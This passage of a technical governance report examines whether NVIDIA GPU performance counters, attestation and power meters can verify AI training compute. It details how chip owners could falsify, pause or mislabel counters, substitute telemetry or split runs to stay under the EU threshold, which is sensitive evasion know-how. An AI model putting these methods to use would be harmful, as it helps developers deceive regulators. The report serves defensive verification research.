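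Users have little reason to interfere either. Centres generally charge them for reserved node time, so a lower FLOP count would save them nothing. The gaps and errors in these records are therefore mostly accidents. They indicate how often measurement fails when nobody is tampering with it, but not how counters would perform if someone stood to gain from a false reading.

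## Who can change, pause or falsify a counter reading?

Anyone with administrator rights on a GPU's host computer can pause the counters, change what they count or edit the results afterwards. The firmware is the first serious barrier to tampering, because the chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. But a reading passes through several layers of software above the firmware before it is recorded, and a company that runs its own machines controls all of those layers.

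### From the record down to the silicon

The top layer is the monitoring program, such as DCGM, which collects and stores the readings. The operator installs it, decides how often it reads the counters and owns the disk that holds the results. Anyone who can write to the file or database that holds a reading can change it months later. A verifier who accepts these records has to trust everyone with that access.

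NVIDIA writes the libraries below it, such as NVML and CUPTI, but they are ordinary files on the operator's computer. The operator can legitimately choose which version to install, and that alone can change a reading, since some versions of DCGM gave wrong values on partitioned GPUs. A verifier has to trust that the files are the ones NVIDIA released. An independent decoder like the one Wang and colleagues wrote would expose a library that altered the numbers only if the buffer it decodes still held the real counts.

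The driver runs inside the operating-system kernel and carries all traffic between the host computer and the GPU. It passes along the configuration that selects which events to count, and it enforces the rules about who may read the counters. NVIDIA published the source code for the kernel part of its Linux driver in 2022, so an operator can build its own version. If a modified driver returned false values, unmodified programs that rely on it would process them normally. A verifier therefore has to trust whoever administers the machine.

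The operator can install GPU firmware but cannot rewrite it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential-computing GPUs, describes how, at startup, code built permanently into the chip checks the signature on the firmware of a small security processor. The driver then asks that processor to start the GPU's main control processor, whose firmware also needs a valid signature. NVIDIA usually ships this firmware with the driver, so the files pass through the operator's computer, but changing them would break the signature. The operator still chooses the release, and an old one may have known flaws, so a verifier needs to know which version the chip is running. The verifier also has to trust NVIDIA, which does not publish the firmware's source code.

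The lowest layer is the silicon, whose counting circuits nobody can change after manufacture without laboratory equipment. A verifier still has to trust that NVIDIA describes each event accurately and that the factory built the chip to NVIDIA's design.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that an administrator on the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use. They assume this from the start, and their experiments test a different kind of measurement. The layers described above support the assumption, since the administrator controls everything between the firmware and the stored record.

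### Why only administrators can read the counters

Until 2019, any program on a computer with an NVIDIA GPU could normally read the performance counters. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) describes a spy program that ran with ordinary user permissions on the same GPU as another user's program. By reading the counters, the spy program could work out the internal structure of the neural network that the other program was using. A related attack on graphics programs identified the websites a person visited and the timing of their keystrokes in a password box.

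The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA before publishing. NVIDIA (2018) rated its severity as low, at 2.2 out of 10, and released corrected drivers in February 2019. According to NIST's *CVE-2018-6260*, the flaw's entry in the US government's database of software flaws, an attacker needs access to the machine itself and can't exploit the flaw over a network.

Since versions 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows, NVIDIA's drivers have let only administrators use the counters by default. NVIDIA's help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* explains how an administrator can lift the restriction. On Linux, a driver setting opens the counters to every user. Changing it permanently may require a reboot, and changing it temporarily means unloading the driver, which stops all work on the machine's GPUs.

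Version R610 of the driver added finer permissions. An administrator can let a particular user or group profile only their own programs, profile the whole device, or record hardware traces. These permissions cover every GPU on the machine that the user can already access. Administrators always keep full access. An inspector checking who can use the counters would have to look at both the older setting and the new permissions, because the older setting can show that access is restricted to administrators even when someone else has been given a separate permission. On Windows, access to the counters is controlled in a settings panel, and NVIDIA's *Manage GPU Performance Counters* warns that the setting may not persist if someone adds or removes a GPU.

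The restriction protects one user's secrets from another user, but it does not protect the count from the administrator, who works for the company that a regulator would be checking. O'Gara and colleagues object that users can control and reset the counters. This objection is accurate for a company that owns its chips, but too broad for a shared cluster, where by default a user needs an administrator's permission.

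The same research also affects how much detail a regulator should ask for, because developers have a legitimate reason to keep detailed readings private if counters can reveal the structure of a neural network. Naghibijouybari and colleagues suggested limiting how often programs can read the counters or how precise the values are. A monthly total of FLOP could still be collected under both limits, and it would reveal far less than a second-by-second record. Secrecy is also a concern in confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data from the machine's owner, and NVIDIA's *HCC Whitepaper v1.0* covers performance counters directly after side-channel attacks.

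### Legitimate pauses

A DCGM pause blanks the readings for every GPU on a machine and, according to NVIDIA, affects every program that uses the monitoring service. Ordinary users issue these pauses on Perlmutter, so permission to pause the readings isn't always limited to administrators.

If a developer tool is already using the counters, DCGM may fail to start collecting and return an error that the resource is in use. The record would then have no entries for that period, not even blank ones. On Hopper and later chips, using NVML's GPM metrics would avoid both blank and missing entries.

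A regulator couldn't treat every gap as a sign of cheating. Counting gaps as work at peak speed would raise the recorded total of a fleet with an OFU of 25% by only about 4% if gaps made up 1% of the time, but by 44% if they made up 10%.

### Three kinds of false reading

Suppose a developer trains a model on 5,000 H100s for 90 days at an OFU of about 34%. The true total is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. To fall below the threshold, the record would have to understate the total by a little over 23%. This could happen in three ways, which would look different to an inspector.

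In the first case, the counters are right but someone reports false values, which could be inserted in the driver, the library or the stored file. The OFU in the record would be 26% instead of 34%, with no gaps or impossible values. A reading of 26% wouldn't look suspicious either, because the average MFU in NVIDIA's 608 training jobs was 25.1%.

An inspector could detect a false reading only if it conflicted with something the falsification didn't affect, such as another copy of the record, a different tool, or other readings from the same chips. For example, tensor activity should never exceed SM activity, because a tensor instruction needs a warp on the SM. A large drop in tensor activity with no change in power or training speed would also need explaining. But DCGM and GPM both depend on the driver, so agreement between them would not rule out a driver that had been tampered with. An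 inspector could also run a matrix multiplication with a known number of operations and compare the reading with the expected value. This would catch an alteration that was always active, but not one that stopped during tests.

A falsified report can also contain genuine readings from another time. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) warn in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that someone could send a verifier telemetry from a permitted job in place of the real job's. These readings would pass every consistency check because a real chip produced them. To detect the substitution, the verifier would need proof of when each reading was taken and which chip it came from.

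In the second case, the reporting is honest but the counter was stopped or set to the wrong event. A stopped counter leaves blanks, errors, zeroes or missing rows, depending on the tool. In the example, the counters would have to be off for about 21 of the 90 days, and any inspector who counted the readings would notice.

A counter set to the wrong event is harder to spot because its values are still plausible. If a field labelled as tensor activity actually tracked the 32-bit pipeline, it would show small, steady numbers with no gaps. The mismatch could be accidental, as in the confusion between Blackwell's Tensor and TC counters. A GPU meter could store the counter's setting with every reading, as the monitoring agent on Blue Waters does. That would expose mistakes and conflicts between tools, but an administrator who falsified the readings could falsify the settings too.

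In the third case, every reading is true but the counters miss some of the work. In the example, about 1,150 of the 5,000 chips could be missing from the list, or the missing work could have run with another cloud provider. Rahman and Tajdari use the term "compute structuring" for deliberately splitting a run between providers to avoid a reporting threshold. Within a chip, a meter that reads only tensor activity misses arithmetic on the ordinary cores, and a meter that assumes 16-bit numbers counts only half of any 8-bit work.

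Other DCGM fields could reveal some of this. However, NVIDIA defines the 32-bit field as covering both integer and floating-point work, so a high value there would justify further questions but would not give a FLOP count. To find missing chips, an inspector would need purchase records, network layouts or a site visit.

| Kind of false reading | What the record would look like | What could expose it |
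|---|---|---|
| True count reported wrongly | Complete and plausible | Disagreement with a separate copy, a known workload or a measurement from outside the computer |
| Counter stopped | Blanks, errors, zeroes or missing rows | Comparing the number of readings with the number expected |
| Counter set to the wrong event | Complete, but inconsistent with other fields | A stored copy of the counter's setting, or a known workload |
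| Work the counter does not see | Complete and true | Other activity fields, chip inventories, records from other providers |

Monfared and colleagues' list of resetting, forging and suppressing covers only the first two kinds. The third kind needs no administrator rights or tampering, so better security on the chip would not prevent it. It is also the easiest to deny, since a developer could say it had misunderstood what it was supposed to count.

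### A cloud customer, a cloud provider and an owner

Rahman and Tajdari consider two people who might want to hide training, either a customer who rents GPUs or an operator who has the hardware. They assume a customer controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, the software that runs virtual machines, or the hardware. An operator controls all the software and can also decide which jobs run where and when.

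Their description of a customer fits someone who rents a container, a package of software that shares the host's operating system. According to NVIDIA's help page, a container can access the counters only if an administrator allows it on the host. But many providers rent out virtual machines with whole GPUs attached, and those customers usually have administrator rights inside the virtual machine and run the driver there.

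| Layer | Cloud customer | Cloud provider | Operator who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring program | Its own copy only | Controls the provider's copy and records | Controls |
| Library | Its own copy only | Controls the provider's copy | Controls |
| Driver | Controls it in many virtual machines, but not in a container | Controls it unless the customer does | Controls |
| Firmware | Cannot rewrite it | Chooses among signed versions | Chooses among signed versions |
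| Silicon | No physical access | Has the chip | Has the chip |

When a provider runs the driver, its records are useful evidence because the customer can't edit them. If the customer runs it instead, any tensor activity readings the provider receives have passed through the customer's software. The provider would still have its own business records, which could be used to estimate an upper limit on the customer's FLOP. Ansari lists chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power draw and network traffic among the things that providers already track, mostly for billing and fraud detection.

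However, a provider might not want to lose its largest customer over a report to a regulator, and some providers are also AI developers. Google, for example, rents out its TPUs and trains its own models on them. It presumably also controls their firmware, in which case a signature on that firmware would prove nothing to a regulator checking Google. Signed firmware is useful on NVIDIA's chips because the company with the signing key is not the company under inspection.

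An honest developer that trains on rented chips might need the provider's readings for its own legal report but be unable to check them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a method for customers who can run programs on a rented GPU but can't read its privileged counters, serial number or firmware state. The customer fingerprints the chip by measuring how long data takes to travel between its parts, and estimates the GPU's location from network delays. In one test with a B200, a Blackwell GPU, the method placed the machine within 44 km of the claimed data centre. This helps a customer check which chip it received, but not whether the provider's operation count is correct.

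Counter readings are hardest to trust when the owner of the chips uses them to train its own models. Such an owner controls everything above the firmware, has physical possession of the chips and may have a reason to understate how much compute it used. The largest developers own at least some of the chips they train on, so a metering rule that worked only for cloud customers would miss important cases.

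### How much protection signed firmware gives

Signed firmware protects only what happens inside the chip. At present, a reading is no longer protected once the driver receives it, so an owner can falsify a record without changing the firmware. Ansari ranks repurposed counters as the weakest design for on-chip metering for a similar reason.

Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to recognise AI training from nine ordinary NVML readings taken once a second, and it was right 98.2% of the time across nine GPU models. They state that this result holds only if the readings are trustworthy. For that, they would want a protected path for reading the counters, data signed with a key held in hardware, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. The protected path would mean trusting the firmware rather than the driver.

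The firmware would then become the main target. Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Commercial companies would mostly look for weaknesses in software, such as a poorly enforced signature check, and current techniques can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack a few chips physically, for example by disturbing the power supply at the right moment. States could edit a chip's circuits in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. The more serious danger is that a state could secretly change the design or manufacture of a whole production run.

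Ansari concludes that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two groups and leaves evidence that inspectors can find when a state is responsible. That seems a reasonable standard for a domestic law, where the likely offender is a company with a reputation to protect and staff who might report it. It is less reassuring for firmware, because a software flaw that works on one chip generally works on every chip of that model. In 2021 NVIDIA introduced a limit on cryptocurrency mining in the driver and firmware of some consumer GPUs, and by 2022 it had failed completely. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) also warns that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat a firmware-based control at a single point of failure, and proposes spreading the control across the chip instead.

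O'Gara and colleagues propose changing the counters themselves. Their monotonic counter can go up but never down, and it keeps its value when the chip loses power. Today's counters are used for short measurements, so they have not needed either property. If a counter recorded lifetime FLOP, an inspector could visit twice a year and subtract the first reading from the second, and pausing DCGM would not affect the result.

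Such a counter is difficult to build because permanent memory is slow and wears out with frequent writing. If the chip saved the total only once an hour, an operator could cut the power just before each save and erase the record of nearly an hour of work. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest value when the power fails. They also mention rounding the total up by a set amount at every restart, so that repeatedly cutting the power would increase the operator's recorded FLOP.

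## Can attestation make counter readings trustworthy?

Counter readings would be much harder to falsify if the GPU signed them with a key that the operator could not copy. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs already contain such a key. They use it for attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of its identity and firmware, but this statement does not include counter readings. Confidential computing, the mode for which NVIDIA first built attestation, also turns the performance counters off.

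### How attestation works

In a blog post about the H100, NVIDIA describes how a user can check a GPU before trusting it with data:

1. Each H100 has its own private key in fuses on the chip. NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and uses it to issue a certificate for that chip.
2. When the GPU starts, it accepts only firmware with a valid signature. It also takes measurements of the firmware, which are short fingerprints that change if the firmware changes.
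3. A verifier sends the GPU a random number and asks for a report. The GPU signs the measurements with its private key. The random number shows that the report is new.
4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that NVIDIA issued the certificate, and asks whether NVIDIA has since revoked it.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each firmware release.

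NVIDIA runs a remote service that does these checks. Users can also run them locally on an isolated network, though their list of revoked certificates may then be out of date.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the hardware prevents the firmware from changing between loading and the next reset. A verifier therefore needs a new report after each reset, but gains little from requesting more between resets.

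### What the report leaves out

According to an answer in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the attestation report covers the firmware stored on the card, the chip's fuses and the firmware the driver loads at startup, but not the driver itself. The user who started the thread had loaded a modified driver and was surprised that verification still passed.

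This is a serious gap for metering, because a GPU could pass attestation while a modified driver reported false values.

In confidential computing, the CPU can attest to the driver. The driver runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU shields from the machine's owner. The CPU can sign a report about the software in that virtual machine. To trust the driver, a verifier needs both this report and the GPU's, and evidence that they come from the same machine.

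Attestation today can confirm that a GPU is genuine and that its firmware is unmodified, but it doesn't cover counter readings. Signing a reading would show which chip produced it and that nobody changed it afterwards. Whether the reading was right would still depend on the counter, its settings and the firmware that read it. A verifier can check a firmware measurement against the correct value, which NVIDIA publishes, but nobody can publish the correct value for a chip's tensor activity on a given day.

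### Confidential mode switches the counters off

Confidential computing protects a customer's data and code from whoever runs the machine, but performance counters can leak some of that information. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA therefore disables the counters in its full confidential mode, CC-On. This mode also restricts the server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use for remote maintenance. The controller can normally read performance counters too, but in CC-On it can obtain only anonymous information about the card's health.

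DCGM's tensor activity depends on the counters, so a meter would have nothing to read in the mode that best protects the driver.

A developer mode, CC-DevTools, restores the counters, but NVIDIA's descriptions of what else it changes conflict. The blog post about the H100 says the mode disables security protections. Nertney and Mandakolathur's 2025 white paper says encryption stays on and the mode only unblocks the counters. Either way, GPUs in this mode fail standard attestation, which clearly identifies them, according to NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for its confidential-computing software. A regulator could write its own rule to accept them, but customers would lose the protection against leaks through the counters.

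The restriction applies to Blackwell as well as Hopper, since the 2025 white paper covers both. It is less clear whether it applies to Rubin, the next generation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin as supporting confidential computing. Counters can leak secrets on any generation, so Rubin's full mode probably disables them too.

Until recently, confidential computing also covered too few GPUs for large training runs. In the August 2025 software release, a confidential virtual machine could use one Blackwell GPU. On Hopper it could use eight GPUs in a protected mode, in which NVIDIA's profiling tools did not work. NVIDIA has since extended confidential computing to whole racks with Vera Rubin, which combines Rubin GPUs with NVIDIA's own CPUs.

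Lost speed is a smaller obstacle. NVIDIA measured minimal slowdown when it ran a large language model in confidential mode on Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Most of the overhead comes from encrypting data that moves between the CPU and the GPU. Training should slow down only a little, because it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it loads.

Attestation could also provide evidence of compute without counters. *Part II* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on signed records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine starts with, and another key signs any code or data it loads later. An auditor with the full logs could calculate the number of operations from the program. The result would resemble the European Commission's design-based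 estimate, with evidence that the program ran. However, the auditor would see the developer's code, and the record would not cover other software the same chips ran at other times.

### What Fleet Intelligence signs

NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, combines counter readings and attestation. It is free for owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. An open-source software agent on each machine sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud.

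According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent collects tensor activity and SM clock speed from DCGM, the two readings that OFU requires. It also collects separate tensor fields for integer, 16-bit and 64-bit work, power draw, traffic between GPUs, and the energy each GPU has used since the driver last loaded. For each machine, it records the driver and firmware versions, the time of the last boot and the GPUs' serial numbers. A regulator could estimate each chip's FLOP from these data.

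As NVIDIA's announcement describes the service, the GPU signs only the integrity evidence. The agent requests signed measurements from the GPU once a day or on demand and sends them to NVIDIA's verifier, which returns a pass or a fail. The counter readings still come through the driver and DCGM, so an operator could falsify them on a GPU that passes every integrity check.

The service could still help a regulator in two ways. First, it shows that Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, unlike Hopper, can attest their firmware without confidential mode, so they can do it while their counters run. Second, NVIDIA receives a copy of the readings soon after the agent takes them, so if an operator edited its own records months later, they would no longer match NVIDIA's copy. The copy would not help if the readings were already false when the agent collected them.

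Someone might also pair a genuine firmware report from one chip with readings from another. In a June 2026 talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed a broader version of this problem among the challenges the industry still has to solve. A verifier has to tie separate components into one trusted system, or an attacker can relay or substitute evidence.

### Three conditions for a trustworthy reading

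The three conditions that Rahman and Tajdari set for trusting their classifier would apply equally to a FLOP meter.

Trustworthy counter readings need a protected path for reading the counters, either inside a secure area of the GPU or through firmware that the chip verifies at startup. The readings also need a signature from a key in the hardware. Each signature should include a fresh random number from the verifier, so that the operator can't resubmit old readings. Finally, the verifier needs proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. Otherwise an operator could install a copy that labels all training as something else or, in a FLOP meter, uses the wrong conversion factor.

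| Condition | What current chips offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Protected read path | Signed firmware that the GPU can attest | A route for readings that avoids the driver, or proof that the driver is genuine |
| Signed readings | A private key in the chip, which signs firmware measurements | Signatures on counter values |
| Verified monitoring software | CPU reports on the software in a confidential virtual machine | Counters that work in full confidential mode |

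Firmware could probably do much of this. Counters leak secrets mainly when someone can read them often and in detail, so the firmware could keep the detailed values inside the chip and release only a signed daily total. Petrie and Aarne point out that the GPU System Processor, a small control processor on NVIDIA's GPUs, can reach everything on the chip. If this processor read the counters and signed the total, the result would not depend on the driver.

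Only NVIDIA could make this change, because the chip accepts only firmware with NVIDIA's signature. Firmware is also open to attack by someone with physical access, and a company that owns its chips has plenty of time to try. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks that disturb the chip's voltage while it checks a signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept unauthorised firmware. NVIDIA says it has added countermeasures, but Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential computing does not defend against sophisticated physical attacks.

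### Meters that the user can't reset

O'Gara and colleagues propose building the protection into the counting circuits. These secure meters would count arithmetic operations, instructions, tensor-core use, and data moving to memory and off the chip. They would reset only in defined circumstances, such as when the owner renews a licence to use the chip. A protected part of the chip would read the meters and sign the results with a private key that never leaves it.

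They would prefer the chip to generate this key itself, so that no copy exists elsewhere. A public register would link each chip's public key to its owner. An attacker who extracted the private key could sign any total in software, and the signature would look genuine.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that, if the meters are secure, a small module that only stores keys and signs data might be enough in place of a full trusted execution environment, a protected area that can run arbitrary programs. The module would be easier to check for flaws and would not slow the chip's main work. The weak point would then be the connection between the meter and the module, because a value corrupted before it reached the module would still get a valid signature. They leave open how to protect that connection and how to prevent unauthorised resets.

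O'Gara and colleagues cite James Petrie's argument that clock cycles are a good choice for a meter that tracks only one quantity, because they are relatively easy to track and harder to tamper with. But clock cycles give only an upper limit on the work done. The H100s in the earlier worked example had a tensor activity of 40%, so counting only cycles would have overstated their work 2.5-fold. A secure counter of tensor operations would be more useful, even if harder to build.

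### Counting across many chips

Even with a secure meter on every chip, a regulator would not know which chips trained which model. Petrie and Aarne's version of the guarantee processor, a small monitor in the same secure enclosure as the AI chip, addresses this problem. In their strongest design, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor.

Each guarantee processor would keep a log with one entry for every chip that could have influenced its data, and the number of FLOP each of them had performed. It would attach the log to any data it sent. The receiving processor would add any new chips to its own log and, for chips already listed, keep the higher number. Suppose that two chips, A and B, work on the same model:

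| Step | Log at chip A | Log at chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its results to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its results to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Both logs add up to the correct total of 3,000 FLOP. If each chip kept only a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000.

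The logs would be small enough to send with the data. Each entry needs 16 bytes for an identifier and 12 for the count, so a log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes. Chips in large training runs often exchange gigabytes at a time.

A developer could try to hide earlier work by saving the results of one run and loading them into the next as if they were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect a sample of the outside data to confirm that people produced it, or that the system could refuse outside data until a set time after it was first registered. If the system stopped each run at 10²⁶ FLOP and imposed a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

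This scheme could expose a run that a developer presented as several smaller ones, or chips that it left off its list. A chip must exchange data to contribute to the model, and that data would arrive either with a log or as unexplained outside data.

However, the total would not quite match the legal one. The log counts everything a chip has done since it last restarted, so it could include failed experiments, which the European Commission's guidelines allow developers to leave out. The guidelines do count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, but the log could omit it if the chips that produced the data never sent anything to the others.

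The scheme also assumes that each guarantee processor has an accurate count for its own chip. Petrie and Aarne say the count could come from performance counters, the kernels' code or power draw. If it came from performance counters, it would include their errors with padding and number formats, and the guarantee processor would have to trust the chip it monitors. The processor could reduce the need for that trust by recalculating a random sample of the chip's results. Repeating the work of one SM on a Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

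So far, the only prototype they mention measures power.

### Time, cost and chips already sold

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for training the largest models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between 2030 and 2034. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without secure hardware is growing quickly.

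Some parts could go into existing machines. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, because data to and from other machines passes through it and some operators already fit cards from other manufacturers. Replacing the server's management module would be easier, but the module is not on the main data path, so its readings would be easier to fake. A third option is a device that sits in a spare expansion slot and reads the GPU's memory directly. At the time of their report, in April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential mode, which protects customers from the operator, blocked that access.

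A firmware update would be the fastest way to get signed totals from Hopper and Blackwell chips. It would not help with most older GPUs, because NVIDIA introduced the built-in hardware root of trust that attestation relies on with Hopper. Any rule that took effect soon would have to accept unsigned readings from older chips or exclude those chips from large training runs.

The price of new hardware is uncertain but probably manageable. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily tolerate an extra cost of 1–2%, rising to 5% to comply with regulations and 20% with strong government support. O'Gara and colleagues also expect the extra cost to be a small share of the price of a leading chip. They are more concerned about disruption, because tamper-proof enclosures could make repairs and cooling harder. If each enclosure raised a false alarm once every ten years, a cluster with 100,000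 enclosures would have about 27 false alarms a day.

### Whom the regulator has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in the manufacturer. NVIDIA issues the certificates, runs the revocation service, writes the firmware and publishes the reference values. Intel, whose own attestation service covers the CPU, says NVIDIA's service verifies the GPU by comparing its evidence with values NVIDIA stores. A regulator can repeat the comparison but can't independently establish that a firmware release counts correctly or has no hidden way to switch the count off.

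That may be acceptable in a domestic system, since NVIDIA is not the company under inspection and has a lot to lose if customers catch it cheating. A government that sees the United States as a rival would be less likely to accept it. Petrie and Aarne propose making the guarantee processor small and simple enough for outsiders to audit. Its designers would publish the design, and inspectors would compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Three processors from different manufacturers could also run the same checks and vote on the result. Updates would need signatures from several parties, so no government or company could change the rules alone.

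Operators also have to trust whoever receives the data. Fleet Intelligence sends NVIDIA much more than a FLOP total, including host names and public IP addresses, and a developer might not want its supplier or a regulator to have a continuous record of its activity. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a backdoor for government agencies. Concerns about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that chips share only narrowly defined data, and only with the owner's knowledge. The guarantee processor could share even less by checking the log locally and releasing only a signed statement that the run had stayed below the limit.

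## Can independent measurements catch a false reading?

Measurements taken outside the operator's computer can expose some false records, mainly those that hide a whole training run or understate the work by a large factor. On the evidence so far, none could reliably detect the 23% understatement that would bring the earlier run on 5,000 H100s below the EU's threshold.

A measurement is independent only if the operator's software can't alter it. The power draw shown in nvidia-smi isn't independent, because it passes through the same driver as the tensor activity reading. An inspector would need a separate meter on the power cable, or a test whose answer is hard to fake.

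### Estimating operations from energy

Every operation uses energy, so an energy reading should help estimate the number of operations. In 2026 a researcher tested this on a workstation with two V100s, using small language models in 88 configurations. The researcher subtracted idle consumption and a fixed overhead from the energy the GPUs used, then divided the rest by a value for the energy used per operation. The researcher fitted that value to a random two thirds of the configurations, tested it on the others, and repeated the process 200 times.

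With power as the only input, the median error was 12.9%. Adding memory activity and traffic between the GPUs raised it to 15.1%, and a small neural network lowered it to 10.4%. When the researcher altered the workloads to mislead the estimators, the median error rose to about 25% in the strongest case, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. The experiment shows how accurate the method can be, but it was not an independent check because the power readings came from nvidia-smi.

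The method did fairly well because the researcher calibrated it on workloads similar to the test workloads. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out if the operator arranged everything in its own favour.

Checking declared work against measured energy is difficult because the energy used per operation varies. On an A100, 16-bit matrix multiplication used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. Across all formats, energy use ranged from 0.79 picojoules per operation for 8-bit numbers to 19.5 for 32-bit numbers. A verifier who knows only what work the operator declared has to accept any energy total that this work could have used. If the declared work used less than the maximum, the operator could have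 used the difference to power undeclared work.

Two limits apply to the hidden work, here as a share of what the chip could do in 16-bit over the same period:

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

In both limits, h is the declared work as a share of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The 0.51 is the lowest energy the team measured for an extra 8-bit operation, and the 0.26 allows for uncertainty about idle power. The 2 is there because 8-bit work runs at twice the 16-bit peak speed. Both limits equal 1.16 when h is 0.42, so in the worst case a meter could fail to rule out hidden 8-bit work equal to 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

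A real operator might not be able to hide that much, because the calculation assumes the most favourable value for every quantity at once. In a direct test, the team ran pairs of jobs that used equal energy, with undeclared work in one job of each pair. The most they hid this way was 41% of capacity.

The limit would fall from 1.16 to 0.34 if the verifier could rerun the declared work on its own hardware and also knew the clock speed, but nobody has a practical way to read the clock from outside. Assuming that hidden work uses as much energy as the real transformer layers the team measured lowers the limit further, to 0.071, and a narrower range for idle power lowers it to 0.059. These last two reductions depend on guesses about what the operator is hiding.

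The energy figures came from NVIDIA's on-chip counter. A reading from a meter on the power cable would also include power conversion losses and possibly cooling power, which would widen the range.

### A worked consistency check

Suppose an external meter shows that an A100 used 7.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a day, an average of 300 watts. The operator's record shows an average tensor activity of 25% at full clock speed, all in 16-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues' cost range, and their idle power of 60 to 101 watts, allow a check:

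1. An activity of 25% is 78 trillion FLOP/s, or 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a day.
2. At the highest cost of 2.19 picojoules, this arithmetic uses 4.1 kWh.
3. A full day at the highest idle power adds 2.4 kWh, for a total of 6.5 kWh.

The arithmetic and idling in the record therefore can't account for 7.2 kWh. Activity would have to be at least 29% to use that much. If the chip drew 60 watts of idle power all day and every operation added 1.10 picojoules, 7.2 kWh would be enough for 70% activity. On these assumptions, the meter reading rules out activity below 29% or above 70%. The top of that range is 2.4 times the bottom, so a record showing 30% would pass even if the true figure were 65%.

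In practice the lower end is weak, because chips also use energy to move data, as Enskat and Wiesner's tests showed. An operator could attribute the missing 0.7 kWh to memory traffic, and the meter reading could not rule that out.

The upper end of the estimate is more reliable, since any energy spent on moving data leaves less for arithmetic. It could help show that a developer stayed below a compute threshold. On the same assumptions, 5,000 A100s that each used 7.2 kWh a day for 30 days could have performed at most about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit, 28% of the EU's threshold. This ceiling would need a safety margin. The 1.10 picojoules per operation already include idle power while the chip is working, so the calculation counts that power twice, and counting it once would raise the ceiling to about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimpson and colleagues also could not control the clock, and a chip running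 at a lower voltage may use less energy per operation.

The range is much wider if the number format is uncertain. The same energy use could correspond to only 10 trillion FLOP/s of 32-bit work, at the highest energy per operation, or to more than 300 trillion FLOP/s of 8-bit work.

### Where to put the meter

Baker and colleagues expect a meter close to the chip to have a smaller error than one for the whole site, which also measures processors, network equipment and cooling that the inspector would have to estimate and subtract. However, a few standard electricity meters could cover a data centre, while precise readings for each chip might require a device between every chip and its power supply. Baker and colleagues suggest putting the meters in tamper-evident cases and inspecting for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

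A site meter would be most useful for finding chips that an operator had left off its list. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the power draw of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip. If an operator left 1,150 of a site's 5,000 chips off the list, the site would draw about 5 megawatts, but the listed chips would account for only 3.85. That 30% excess would be hard to explain as measurement error. The check would fail if the unlisted chips were at another site or had their own generators, and a large power draw doesn't by itself identify a site as an AI data centre.

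### Identifying the kind of work

Some measurements can show what kind of work a chip was doing, though not how many operations it performed. They could expose an operator who recorded a training run as inference (running a finished model) or as idle time.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Software trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because power draw dips briefly each time the model's weights are updated.

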